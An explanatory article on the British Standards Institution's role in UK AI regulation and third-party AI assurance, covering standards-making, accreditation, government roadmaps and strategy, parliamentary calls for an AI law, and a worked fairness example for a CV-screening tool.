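# BSI in UK AI regulation and AI assurance policy

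## What BSI does and how it is tied to government

The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the United Kingdom's national standards body. It publishes British Standards, which are agreed documents on good practice, and represents the country in the international organisations that write standards. It also runs a business that sells certification, testing and training. Both activities matter for AI policy because the UK has no general AI law. Since a 2021 roadmap and a 2023 white paper, UK governments have relied instead on existing regulators working with voluntary standards, and on a market of firms that check AI systems for a fee.

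That policy has to address how people who buy or are affected by an AI system can tell whether it is sound. An employer who buys software for sorting job applications usually cannot inspect how it works, and the applicants know even less about it. Equality and data protection law apply to the outcome, and a regulator can investigate once something has gone wrong, but no AI statute sets out what the supplier must prove before the sale.

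### From standard to accreditation

Assurance means measuring and evaluating whether an AI system deserves trust and telling others the result. The process is meant to begin with a standard, a document that sets out requirements or good practice agreed by interested parties, which BSI publishes in the UK. An assurer then examines the system, or the organisation behind it, against the standard. In third-party assurance, the assurer is a firm that neither built nor uses the system. If an independent body finds that the system or organisation meets the requirements, it can issue a certificate, which an employer can ask to see before signing a contract.

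The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) confirms that the organisations that certify, test and inspect are competent and impartial, so that people can trust the certificates they issue. This confirmation is called accreditation. The then Department for Trade and Industry set up UKAS in 1995 by merging several public and private bodies into a single national body, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *MoU DBT and UKAS 2023* (2023). The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) is responsible for the science of measurement, which test results depend on. The government's guidance page *Standardisation* groups standards, measurement, accreditation, conformity assessment (certification, testing and inspection) and market surveillance under the name "national quality infrastructure".

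In this chain, BSI is the only body that may publish British Standards, but it competes with many others to provide certification.

A certificate's scope matters as much as its issuer. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies and procedures for handling AI. Auditors who certify a supplier against it examine how the supplier assigns responsibility, assesses risk and deals with faults. They do not measure how often its software rejects qualified applicants, so a well-run supplier can still sell a poor tool. Measuring that error rate requires a product test with a defined measure, suitable test data and a pass threshold. The management certificate is still useful because a tool that passes a test can behave differently after an update, and the certificate covers how the supplier controls updates.

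*Written evidence submitted by the British Standards Institution*, which a parliamentary committee received in June 2020, describes standards as "voluntary and separate from legal and regulatory systems". A contract or a law can still require them. Under British product law, a minister can also designate a standard. A manufacturer that follows a designated standard may claim a "presumption of conformity" with the corresponding legal requirements, though contrary evidence can overturn that presumption. This arrangement works only where a law sets requirements. The UK has such laws for many products but no general one for AI, so for most AI systems the buyer or the regulator decides how much weight to give a certificate.

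### A chartered body with a business attached

BSI dates from 1901 and operates under a Royal Charter. Parliament has never given it the role of national standards body by statute, as BSI (2024) noted when announcing its latest agreement with ministers. That agreement, BSI's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), took effect on 16 September 2024 and replaced one from 2002. A deputy director in the business department signed it for the government. The memorandum is not legally binding, and either side can end it on a year's notice after consulting the other.

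In the Memorandum, the government recognises BSI as the UK member of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which jointly publish ISO/IEC 42001, and of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. The government also pays an annual grant towards standards work that the market might not fund. In return, BSI undertakes to help produce any standard that ministers need for legislation or public procurement, and keeps a seat for a government representative on its standards policy committee. Officials also sit on the technical committees. Before a draft British Standard goes out to consultation, and again at final approval, they are to indicate whether the government is likely to accept it for regulation or purchasing. Ministers promise to respect BSI's independence.

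Over 85% of BSI's catalogue consists of international and European standards, according to its *Written evidence submitted by the British Standards Institution to the Ofcom consultation*, a response to the communications regulator's plans for 2026–27. BSI's policy is to adopt international standards as British ones, and the government supports a model under which BSI then withdraws any conflicting national standard. British influence over an AI standard therefore depends largely on the people BSI sends to the international committees and on the position they agree at home beforehand. BSI reports having more than 13,000 experts and about 1,200 technical committees. Because BSI remains in CEN and CENELEC, British experts are also contributing to the standards that will support the European Union's AI Act, which has no British equivalent.

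The Charter also permits BSI to sell assessment, inspection, testing, certification, training and consultancy, provided that this does not prejudice its standards work. These services include AI testing and certification. According to BSI's *Annual Report & Financial Statements 2024*, BSI has no shareholders, reinvests its profits and is divided into Knowledge Solutions, Assurance Services, Regulatory Services and Consulting Services. Knowledge Solutions is responsible for the standards work. The standards and commercial work are not fully separate, because Knowledge Solutions also provides consulting and advisory services related to standards, according to BSI's *Annual Report & Accounts 2025*.

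The Memorandum sets up a "ring fence" between the two sides. BSI may spend the government's grant only on its work as national standards body, and must keep that money separate from the rest of its finances. Managers may not run the standards side in a way that favours the commercial side and harms standards users. If the two sides collaborate, BSI must offer similar opportunities to outside firms as far as competition law requires. BSI also guarantees that British Standards will not discriminate between certifiers. It promises only "all reasonable efforts" to ensure the same for European and international standards and for the documents it produces itself by a faster process. This is presumably because BSI does not control the foreign committees, but that would not explain the weaker promise for its own documents.

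BSI may, however, use profits from its commercial businesses to fund standards work, and normally will if that work runs at a loss. The government therefore gets a national standards body partly supported by the sale of certificates, and critics who object that BSI gains from official reliance on standards can point to this arrangement. The safeguards are real but weak, because the Memorandum gives outsiders no enforceable rights. A rival certifier that suspected favouritism would have to complain to the department or try a claim under competition law.

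### British Standards, PAS and Flex

A full British Standard requires the widest agreement. BSI assigns it to a standing committee whose members come from business, government, consumer groups, universities, regulators and trade unions. The committee must reach consensus and put the draft to open public consultation. It remains responsible for the text afterwards and reviews it periodically. The broad membership is meant to stop any one supplier from writing the rules to suit itself. Wide agreement also takes time, and both signatories of the Memorandum acknowledge that slow or outdated standards can hinder innovation. Delay is a particular problem in AI because developers may replace a model before a committee has agreed how to describe it.

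BSI offers the PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, for urgent needs. One or more outside sponsors commission it. BSI then engages a technical author to write the draft and convenes a steering group, which typically has 8 to 12 active members, according to BSI's *Developing a PAS to meet an immediate market need*. After a public consultation, the steering group works through the comments and must agree the text by consensus. BSI's *PAS 0:2022* (2022), the rulebook for these documents, also provides for a wider review panel. BSI's *PAS*, a page for would-be sponsors, estimates that the whole process takes 9 to 12 months.

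A PAS is faster to produce than a formal British Standard largely because fewer people have to agree, and one of them is the sponsor who asked for the document. BSI's rules require the steering group to be broadly representative, which limits the sponsor's influence without removing it. For this reason, the Memorandum does not treat a PAS as a formal British Standard. BSI undertakes to prevent confusion between the two and to seek to convert a PAS into a full standard later where the market will accept it.

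BSI Flex takes this further. BSI publishes a version quickly and revises it in short cycles as practice changes, rather than aiming for one settled text. BSI told Ofcom that this route, like the PAS, has rules on representation and process, but did not specify who must approve each new version. The faster pace creates a problem for anyone issuing certificates, because a certificate against one version may soon refer to a superseded text.

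BSI says many of these quicker documents have formed the basis of new projects at ISO. A country that brings a finished draft to ISO has an advantage over those that bring only comments.

### The AI Standards Hub

Few AI companies have staff who follow standards committees, and consumer groups and academics have even fewer. The government tried to widen participation with the AI Standards Hub, which it announced on 12 January 2022 in *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, led the pilot with support from BSI and NPL. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the Office for AI backed it.

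In the pilot, the partners were to gather information about AI standards in one accessible place, bring people together through events and an online platform, produce training materials, and explore collaboration with similar initiatives abroad. The Hub does not itself write standards or certify anything. Ministers linked it to the 2021 assurance roadmap, arguing that assurers need a common basis for their checks.

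BSI mainly contributes expertise and access to the committees that draft standards. The AI Standards Hub names Sahar Danesh, a BSI government engagement manager, as a founding partner, and lists several of her colleagues who work on standards, along with two consulting managers. The available training includes webinars on adopting ISO/IEC 42001.

It is unclear whether public money still pays for the Hub. In its evidence to Ofcom, BSI described the Hub, which was evidently still active at the time, as "supported by government". That phrase could equally mean endorsement or funding, and BSI gave no sum, grant or end date. The departments that might fund the Hub have since changed.

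### Who in government is responsible

The business department manages the government's relationship with BSI. Its Office for Product Safety and Standards sets general policy on standards-making, and the department pays the grants, including support for consumer representatives on committees. From 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led on AI policy and digital standards, so BSI dealt with the business department about its status and funding, and with DSIT about the purpose of AI standards.

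In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. The government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, distributed its work among three departments:

- The business department became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) and took over science and innovation.
- The culture department, renamed the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, received telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service.
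- The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector, and the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced models.

The change had little effect on the standards system. BSI's sponsor department survived, renamed BIST, and also took over sponsorship of NPL, according to an internal list reported in Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?*. BIST is now responsible for relations with BSI, UKAS and NPL, which is a tidier arrangement.

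AI policy is less settled. On 8 September three ministers wrote to the Commons science and technology committee to explain how responsibilities had been divided. They assigned AI growth, investment and infrastructure to the business department, but conceded that a "small number of policy areas" had yet to be allocated, according to Koopman (2026) in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. The government expected to finish the transfers by the end of that month, MLex reported in *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). In mid-October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, was still asking which minister led on AI and copyright, as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) records. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, had warned in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus,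 expertise and coordination* that dispersal among three departments with wider briefs would make coordination much harder.

No published source establishes where the AI assurance team went after DSIT closed. The department had issued its plan for the AI assurance market in September 2025, and in June 2026 the government launched an AI assurance consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). Neither the July fact sheet nor the press accounts of the September letter assign AI assurance to any part of government. It would fit in BIST, which has ties to BSI and UKAS and a remit for AI growth, or in the Cabinet Office, which has AI strategy and the AI Security Institute. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works across both, so his appointment does not show which one has the team. In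 November 2026 the government's website still listed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) under the abolished department, though that may only show who first published it.

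## How UK AI regulation came to rely on voluntary standards

### The 2021 assurance roadmap

UK ministers planned a market for checking AI before they had decided how to regulate AI. They promised a plan for that market in the National AI Strategy of September 2021. Three months later, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that advised on the use of data and AI, published it as *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). Chris Philp, then the technology minister, wrote in the foreword that the coming white paper on regulation would treat assurance both as a market-based way to manage AI risks and as a complement to regulation. The centre wanted a thriving assurance industry within five years, by the end of 2026.

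The centre's model was the UK cyber security industry, which in 2019 had 43,000 full-time workers and added almost £4 billion to the economy. The main international standards for information security (ISO/IEC 27001) and quality management (ISO 9001) both grew out of British ones. The centre thought the UK could do the same with AI by developing good practice early and then selling the related checking services abroad. The policy therefore had both an industrial and a protective purpose from the start.

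According to the centre, organisations have to solve two problems before people can have good reason to trust an AI system. The information problem is getting reliable evidence about whether the system deserves trust, and the communication problem is conveying that evidence in a form that suits the person who has to decide. For example, a developer of hiring software may hold thousands of test results that mean nothing to a personnel manager. The manager may buy a bad tool for lack of good evidence, or may reject a good one because nobody has explained the evidence, and the centre counted such rejections as a loss too.

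In a longer version of the roadmap, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation borrowed its model of an assurance engagement from accountancy. An engagement has three parties: the one responsible for the system, the one who examines it and the one who relies on the result. They need an agreed subject and suitable criteria to judge it by, which standards are meant to supply. They also need enough evidence of the right kind, and a conclusion.

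The centre set six priorities: demand for assurance, a competitive market to supply it, standards, a trustworthy profession of assurers, regulation, and independent research. It wanted regulators to set requirements that an assurer could check. It also said there were too many separate standards efforts and asked for them to be consolidated. It most wanted standards for AI management systems and risk management "that organisations can be certified against", along with measurement standards to build agreement on how to measure an AI system's risks and performance.

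The centre mentioned certification only for the management and risk standards. It asked for measurement standards to provide common understanding, a more modest aim. ISO and IEC published the requested management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. Measurement has proved harder to turn into a pass-or-fail test that assurers can apply.

### The 2023 white paper and its three layers of standards

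The government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in March 2023. It contains five principles for anyone who develops or uses AI:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and get it put right

Ministers left existing regulators to apply these principles in their own fields and did not put them into law. They argued that a new statute might burden businesses and would be hard to keep up to date with the technology. They expected to legislate once parliamentary time allowed, to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. That duty would have applied only to regulators, and ministers said they might drop it if the voluntary arrangement worked.

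Principles this broad tell a software supplier very little about what to do on Monday morning. The white paper's answer was technical standards, which regulators could encourage in three layers:

- General standards would apply in every sector. They cover matters such as management systems, risk and quality, and several regulators could recommend the same ones, giving a firm that answers to more than one regulator a common starting point.
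- Issue-specific standards would deal with a particular problem, such as bias or a lack of transparency, where the use of AI raised it.
- Sector-specific standards would help firms meet one regulator's own requirements or performance measures, for example in medical devices.

Under the scheme, a regulator can choose whether to recommend a standard, and a firm can then choose whether to follow it. A firm that ignores the standard breaks no AI rule but is still subject to general law.

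BSI's role in this scheme came from its existing work on the international committees and for the AI Standards Hub, which ministers expected to help firms find and use standards. The scheme gave BSI no duties or powers.

In its February 2024 response to the consultation, the government kept the five principles and the decision not to legislate for them. It asked leading regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April, set aside £10 million to improve their skills and tools, and issued initial guidance on applying the principles, with pointers to relevant standards. In a larger change, ministers accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which do not fall neatly within any one regulator's field, would probably need binding requirements in time.

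Labour won the election that July and promised in the King's Speech to seek such requirements. No AI bill had followed by December 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology instead turned its attention back to the assurance market in its September 2025 plan.

### A CV-screening tool under the fairness principle

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to screen CVs from 100 women and 100 men, and the tool shortlists 30 of the women and 45 of the men. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.45, a ratio of 0.67, so a woman is two-thirds as likely as a man to be shortlisted. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On a standard test for comparing two proportions, a gap at least this large would occur only about 3% of the time if the tool selected both groups at the same underlying rate.

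The fairness principle covers the case but has no legal force, so regulators have to use their existing powers. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act 2010, and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces the law on how the tool uses applicants' personal data. Under the Act, a practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can show it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act specifies no ratio, so if a rejected applicant sued, an employment tribunal would weigh the gap against the employer's reasons for using the tool.

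A regulator that wanted to give employers something more practical would look to the issue-specific layer. In an annex to the white paper, officials suggested ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 document on bias in AI systems, as relevant to fairness. It describes several ways to measure bias, and they can disagree. One of them, demographic parity, compares the selection rates of the two groups. Another, equality of opportunity, compares the rates among qualified applicants only. Suppose that 40 of the women and 60 of the men were qualified, and that the tool shortlisted nobody who was not:

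| | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Shortlisted | 30 | 45 | |
| Selection rate | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Qualified applicants (assumed) | 40 | 60 | |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The tool favours men under demographic parity but treats men and women alike under equality of opportunity. How far the second result can be trusted depends on who decided which applicants were qualified. If managers who had undervalued women for years made that judgement, the equal figures of 0.75 would not show their bias.

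The employer can use ISO/IEC TR 24027 to calculate both figures, but not to decide which matters more for this job or whether 0.67 is acceptable, because those are judgements about fairness and law. Since 1978, US federal agencies have used a rule of thumb that a selection ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This tool's ratio would fall below that threshold. Government agencies chose the threshold, and no British regulator has adopted an equivalent.

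No one can certify the tool against ISO/IEC TR 24027 either. It is a technical report (TR), a type of document that ISO and IEC use for information, and their drafting rules do not allow it to contain requirements that a tool could pass or fail. An assessor could use its formulas for what the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation called a bias audit, an examination of a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias, and report the ratio of 0.67. The employer would then have evidence but no criteria, in the terms that the centre took from accountancy. The centre recognised part of this difficulty in 2021, when it warned that nobody could give formal guarantees that an AI system's outputs were fair.

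The employer could fill the gap by contract, for instance by requiring a ratio of at least 0.8 and paying an independent tester to check it. Ministers intended voluntary assurance to work this way, but the employer would choose the threshold and may have little reason to set a demanding one, while applicants would have no say. The supplier could not meet the target simply by applying easier criteria to women, because treating applicants differently by sex is generally also unlawful.

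### The Digital Standards Strategy and a security standard that took another route

The UK government restated its support for standards in *Shaping Tomorrow*, its first strategy for digital standards, which was published on 17 June 2026 and runs to 2030. It described standards as "a more flexible alternative to regulation", arguing that voluntary documents outside the law can adapt more easily as technology changes. In the executive summary, it made the milder claim that standards can "complement regulation and reduce red tape". The difference matters for AI because a standard that complements a law helps firms meet an obligation they already have, while one that replaces a law works only if firms want to follow it or their customers insist.

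The flexibility argument is also weaker than it looks, because standards committees can be slow too. Some of the economic evidence comes from BSI, which has a stake in the findings. The government cited a BSI report in which 81% of surveyed businesses said standards gave a sustained boost to productivity, and a study attributing around 23% of UK GDP growth since 2000 to standards. Neither figure shows whether voluntary standards protect people from faulty AI.

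The strategy recognises BSI's role but does not give it a new one. The UK government listed BSI among eleven standards organisations and noted that BSI is also the national member of ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. It promised to keep working with the national quality infrastructure, in which it included BSI. It also promised to support wider participation in standards-writing through initiatives such as the AI Standards Hub, and to report publicly on progress each year. It named the ITU Council and the ETSI Board as examples of governing bodies where it wanted more British experts. It said its approach was "unlikely to change significantly".

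The AI standard that the government held up as a success, EN 304 223, came from ETSI. It sets baseline security requirements for AI systems across their life cycle. It draws on the UK's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, in which the government had set out what it wanted before ETSI began work on the standard. Officials from the science department and the National Cyber Security Centre also contributed heavily to the ETSI text.

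ETSI suited that method because companies and government departments can join it and propose texts directly, whereas at ISO and IEC, BSI represents Britain. ETSI has more than 900 members. BSI still had a role, because ETSI consults national standards organisations and asks them to vote before it adopts a European Standard, but it probably took part late, after others had settled most of the content.

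Officials had already decided what secure AI should involve, so ETSI could turn their code into requirements that an assessor can check. For the CV-screening tool, no public body has decided how large a gap between men and women in hiring is too large, and a committee of volunteers is poorly placed to decide it for them. Security is the easier subject, though, because almost everyone agrees that attackers should not be able to tamper with a system.

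### Critics and the case for an AI law

Some early critics wanted to extend the standards policy rather than replace it. In February 2024, days before the government responded on the white paper, a Lords committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). It called for accredited standards and common auditing methods, but advised against sweeping legislation aimed at large language models, the systems behind chatbots. UKAS accredits organisations, not documents, so "accredited standards" presumably meant standards that accredited bodies could check against. Without common methods, two honest auditors in the hiring example could examine the same 200 applications and reach opposite verdicts because they had chosen different measures.

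By the autumn of 2026, parliamentary committees were asking for legislation. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It wanted bans on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for others. The committee found the existing law "patchy and confused" and saw no single body co-ordinating the regulators. It was particularly worried about discrimination, and heard of AI systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It also objected that powerful developers can pass liability to organisations that use their systems but are often less able to spot a fault. An employer with a biased CV tool is in that position, and a voluntary standard helps the employer only if the supplier agrees to follow it and show the results.

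The Commons committee that oversees the business department dealt with the most advanced models. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, it observed that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It identified ten gaps, including:

- no definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds
- no statutory power to gain access to models
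- no independent verification of developers' safety claims
- no mandatory incident reporting
- no power to restrict or halt deployment

The committee said five approaches might be needed together, including targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention. It praised the AI Security Institute but noted that it is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary co-operation. Companies can refuse to show the institute a model before release, and nobody can compel them to act when its assessment differs from their own.

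The committee's strongest argument against the standards policy is that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". It was writing about frontier models, but the reasoning applies equally to the hiring ratio, because technical experts can agree on how to measure a risk but have no mandate to say how much of it other people should bear.

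Other parts of the same report support the government's case. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepted that regulation would have to become more flexible to keep pace with the technology, and ministers make the same argument for standards. It also noted that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. A UK law could govern the sale and use of those models in the UK, but it would have much less influence over how companies train them or use them internally before release.

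Ministers have not ruled out a law. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later the government told the Lords that existing regulators would continue to deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It gave the human rights committee much the same answer on 20 November, stressing the role of specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

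Burnham went further on the dangers on 30 November, telling the Commons Liaison Committee, a panel of select committee chairs, that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. When asked about an AI bill, however, he indicated that common international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported. The government has set no timetable for a bill. Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in November 2027, though he accepted that some safeguards might have to start sooner.

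Seeking international agreement first makes British legislation wait on governments that may never agree, although common rules would be harder for developers to avoid because they work across borders. In September, President Trump told a United Nations meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, hours before Burnham called at the same meeting for "a single set of global principles and standards", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. A rule on hiring software, which British employers use on British applicants, does not need to wait for an agreement on frontier models.

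The government's international plan mentions standards but not BSI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the government proposed four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. It tasked the AI Security Institute with publishing details of "new international standards" before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These may be commitments between governments rather than consensus documents like those BSI and ISO produce. For the independent checks, Burnham suggested that experts might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). This is quite different from a certifier auditing a supplier against ISO/IEC 42001.

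The parliamentary committees that want an AI law have not proposed a role for BSI in it either. Neither the human rights committee nor the business committee mentions BSI or technical standards in its report's summary, although the business committee sees AI assurance as a promising export. The designated standards used in product law are a possible model. An AI law that used standards in the same way would give BSI's committees real influence over what developers must do, and Parliament would first have to decide what the standards were meant to achieve.

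## Plans for independent AI assurance and for checking the assurers

### Guidance, a self-assessment tool and a market survey

The government's approach relied on firms buying assurance, but in 2024 many of them barely knew what it was. DSIT began with guidance that imposed no duties. Early that year its Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the renamed Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, published an updated introduction to the main checking methods and technical standards, written for firms without specialist staff. In March it added advice for employers who buy AI for recruitment.

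DSIT next planned a self-assessment tool called AI Management Essentials. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published that November, described it as a free baseline of good practice for organisations of any size. DSIT drew it from ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Suppliers would answer questions about their own practices, and nobody outside would check the answers. DSIT hoped to build the tool into government procurement, which would have given suppliers a commercial reason to use it. It consulted on a draft that winter but did not mention the tool in its September 2025 roadmap, and it is unclear whether a final version appeared.

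The November report also contained DSIT's first survey of the assurance market. The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated the market's size. DG Cities, another consultancy, ran an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and interviewed 30 senior leaders in connected and self-driving vehicles, financial services and recruitment. The research agency Thinks held focus groups with 35 members of the public.

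Of the business leaders, 98% knew of risk assessments, but only 62% knew of bias audits and 35% of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI complied with existing UK rules. Focus group members said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer. They mostly wanted shortcuts such as a familiar brand or a kitemark. This is promising for BSI, which owns the original Kitemark.

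### Why the official figures differ

DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK in 2024, employing 12,572 people and contributing £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus the cost of what they buy in). That is not a count of independent checkers:

| Type of firm | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
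| Specialist assurance firms | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

Developers, the largest group, include companies that build the systems that need checking. The specialists are mostly small but account for £0.36 billion of the total. A government study had found only 17 of them in 2023.

In its 2025 roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the figure of 524 in the foreword and, a few paragraphs later, an estimate of 161 "UK-based assurance firms". It attributed the smaller number to the November 2024 analysis, but the report on that analysis does not contain it, and no combination of the four groups adds up to 161. The wording suggests that 524 may cover every company active in the British market and 161 only those based in the UK, but DSIT has not confirmed this.

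DSIT's two forecasts for the AI assurance market in 2035 differ because the second rests on a more hopeful assumption. The 2024 forecast of £6.53 billion assumed that the market would keep growing as it had over the previous five years, even with many barriers still in place. The 2025 forecast of £18.8 billion assumes that the barriers to widespread AI adoption are removed, and DSIT did not explain in the roadmap how it had modelled this. Both forecasts start from £1.01 billion, so the first implies growth of about 18.5% a year and the second about 30%. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, blurred the difference in the 2024 foreword by presenting £6.53 billion as something the market could exceed "if action is taken", although the analysts expected the market to reach that figure without much action.

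### The four barriers in the 2025 roadmap

DSIT had promised the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* by the end of 2024 and published it on 3 September 2025. It identified four barriers: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

Quality came first because buyers cannot easily tell a good assurer from a bad one. Some certificates in AI assurance skills existed, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, had also found that 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or incorporated metrics that could cause harm. The roadmap reported this as up to 38% of tools that "may utilise" such metrics, which is a stronger claim because a tool can mention a metric without using it. The technical standards that could define what a good check involves were still in development.

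Assurance firms also struggled to recruit. An AI auditor may need to understand machine learning, law, governance and the client's sector. In research for DSIT, the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors must be able to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. It also found that firms trained auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use.

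Even a capable auditor depends on the client for information. Some services need only documents about how a firm manages its AI, while others need the training data or the inner workings of the model. Firms may refuse to share this information to protect commercial confidentiality, or because they do not know what an assurer needs and fear revealing too much. DSIT listed possible remedies, including secure computing environments in which an auditor can examine a system without taking anything away. The AI Security Institute had piloted one with Anthropic, an AI developer, and OpenMined, which works on privacy technology. But for the assurance market as a whole, DSIT committed only to mapping what information assurers need, as a basis for best-practice guidelines.

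Guidelines may be enough when the client wants a good report and the auditor can refuse to write one. They are much weaker when a developer sees no need for a report. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even the AI Security Institute relies on developers' goodwill. A private assurer has less than the Institute to offer a developer in return for access.

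The last barrier was that testing methods lag behind AI systems, and investors have little incentive to fund new methods. DSIT had already run a small grant competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which gave four teams a little over £500,000 in total for new ways to audit AI for bias. One project dealt with recruitment. The competition ended in March 2025.

All four barriers concern supply. A year earlier DSIT had treated weak demand as a separate problem, and had found that most customers bought assurance to protect their reputations. A company whose customers never ask about bias has little reputational reason to pay for a bias audit, however good the auditors become. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, argued in 2024 for mandatory assurance standards, which would create demand by law. Compulsion would reach the firms that voluntary assurance misses, but it would also make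 them buy checks whose quality DSIT could not vouch for. The case for it is therefore strongest in areas such as security, where assessors already have agreed requirements to check against.

Buyers and insurers can require AI assurance without legislation, and demand for it may be growing. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, reported in *One year on* (2026) that investors, insurers and procurement teams increasingly ask for evidence of assurance, but it gave no figures.

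### Three ways to check an assurer

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology compared three ways to deal with the quality problem: certifying the people who do the work, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them.

A professional body would check individuals' knowledge and skills. It could certify people who complete approved training, or register those whose experience meets a professional standard. DSIT's model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a standard of competence for security workers and recognises specialisms within it. Certified staff would give customers a reason to trust a firm, and newcomers would have a clearer route into the work. But DSIT noted that the courses and qualifications a profession needs hardly exist yet, and that it is hard to draw boundaries with data science, cyber security and privacy work. It thought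 a regulated industry body would be premature.

To certify a process, a certification body would examine one method that an assurer uses, such as a bias audit or a performance test, and issue a quality mark if the method met a standard. Customers would know what they were buying, and a mark based on an international standard could help British firms sell abroad. But certification is slow and expensive, which favours large firms. DSIT cited a 2021 survey in which approval under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme for IT product security, took an average of six months to a year. Assurers also combine methods differently for each client, and a certificate can discourage them from changing a method as practice improves. DSIT worried most that certificates might imply a consensus about good practice that does not exist.

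To accredit an assurance firm, UKAS would assess whether it is competent, impartial and consistent. Accreditation would give the firm a recognised mark and help customers find it through CertCheck, UKAS's online register. But assurance firms do such different things that it is hard to write one set of requirements for all of them, and UKAS has few standards to work from. DSIT suggested a nearer-term substitute, in which an accredited certifier could check a firm's management system. This would show that the firm runs its business consistently, but not that its bias audits are sound.

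DSIT chose to start with the people who do assurance, because demand for professional recognition was growing and BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals. It judged the market too immature for the other two methods, mainly because the standards were too few and too new. A skills framework is easier to start on, since people can agree that an auditor should understand statistics before they agree which statistic to use. Standards are still needed, because without them a registered auditor would have no official threshold for the CV-screening tool.

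The order in which DSIT backs assurance methods matters commercially to BSI, whose assurance business consists largely of certifying organisations and testing products. BSI also sells AI training and qualifications, so a new profession would bring it some trade, but DSIT's decision to start there suits a membership body such as BCS better. BSI can still sell its other services, but it must persuade customers of their value without the backing of an official scheme. It can also influence how long the delay lasts, because its committees help to write the missing standards.

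DSIT left the certification of AI products out of the roadmap's scope. An employer might therefore learn that an auditor is qualified, that the audit method is sound or that the audit firm is competent, but none of the three approaches would certify the hiring software itself.

### BSI as an example, and as an accredited certifier

The roadmap uses BSI as its example of process certification. BSI's Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service examines a client's algorithms, models and data to verify that an AI system performs as intended. BSI uses ISO/IEC TR 24027, the technical report on bias, to make its measurements consistent, and DSIT suggested that a future certification against that document could build trust in audit processes. The document contains no requirements, so someone would first have to turn its contents into requirements. The certificate would cover BSI's testing methods,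 so presumably another organisation would have to issue it.

Corsight AI was the first biometrics company to complete the service, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight first to complete BSI's AI facial recognition trustworthiness evaluation*. BSI now sells what appears to be the same service under the name AI Performance. According to BSI's *About AI Performance*, it tests performance, robustness and fairness. One client, the software company iVolution, received a "Letter of Confirmation", according to a BSI case study. Such a cautious name is sensible where the standards set no pass mark.

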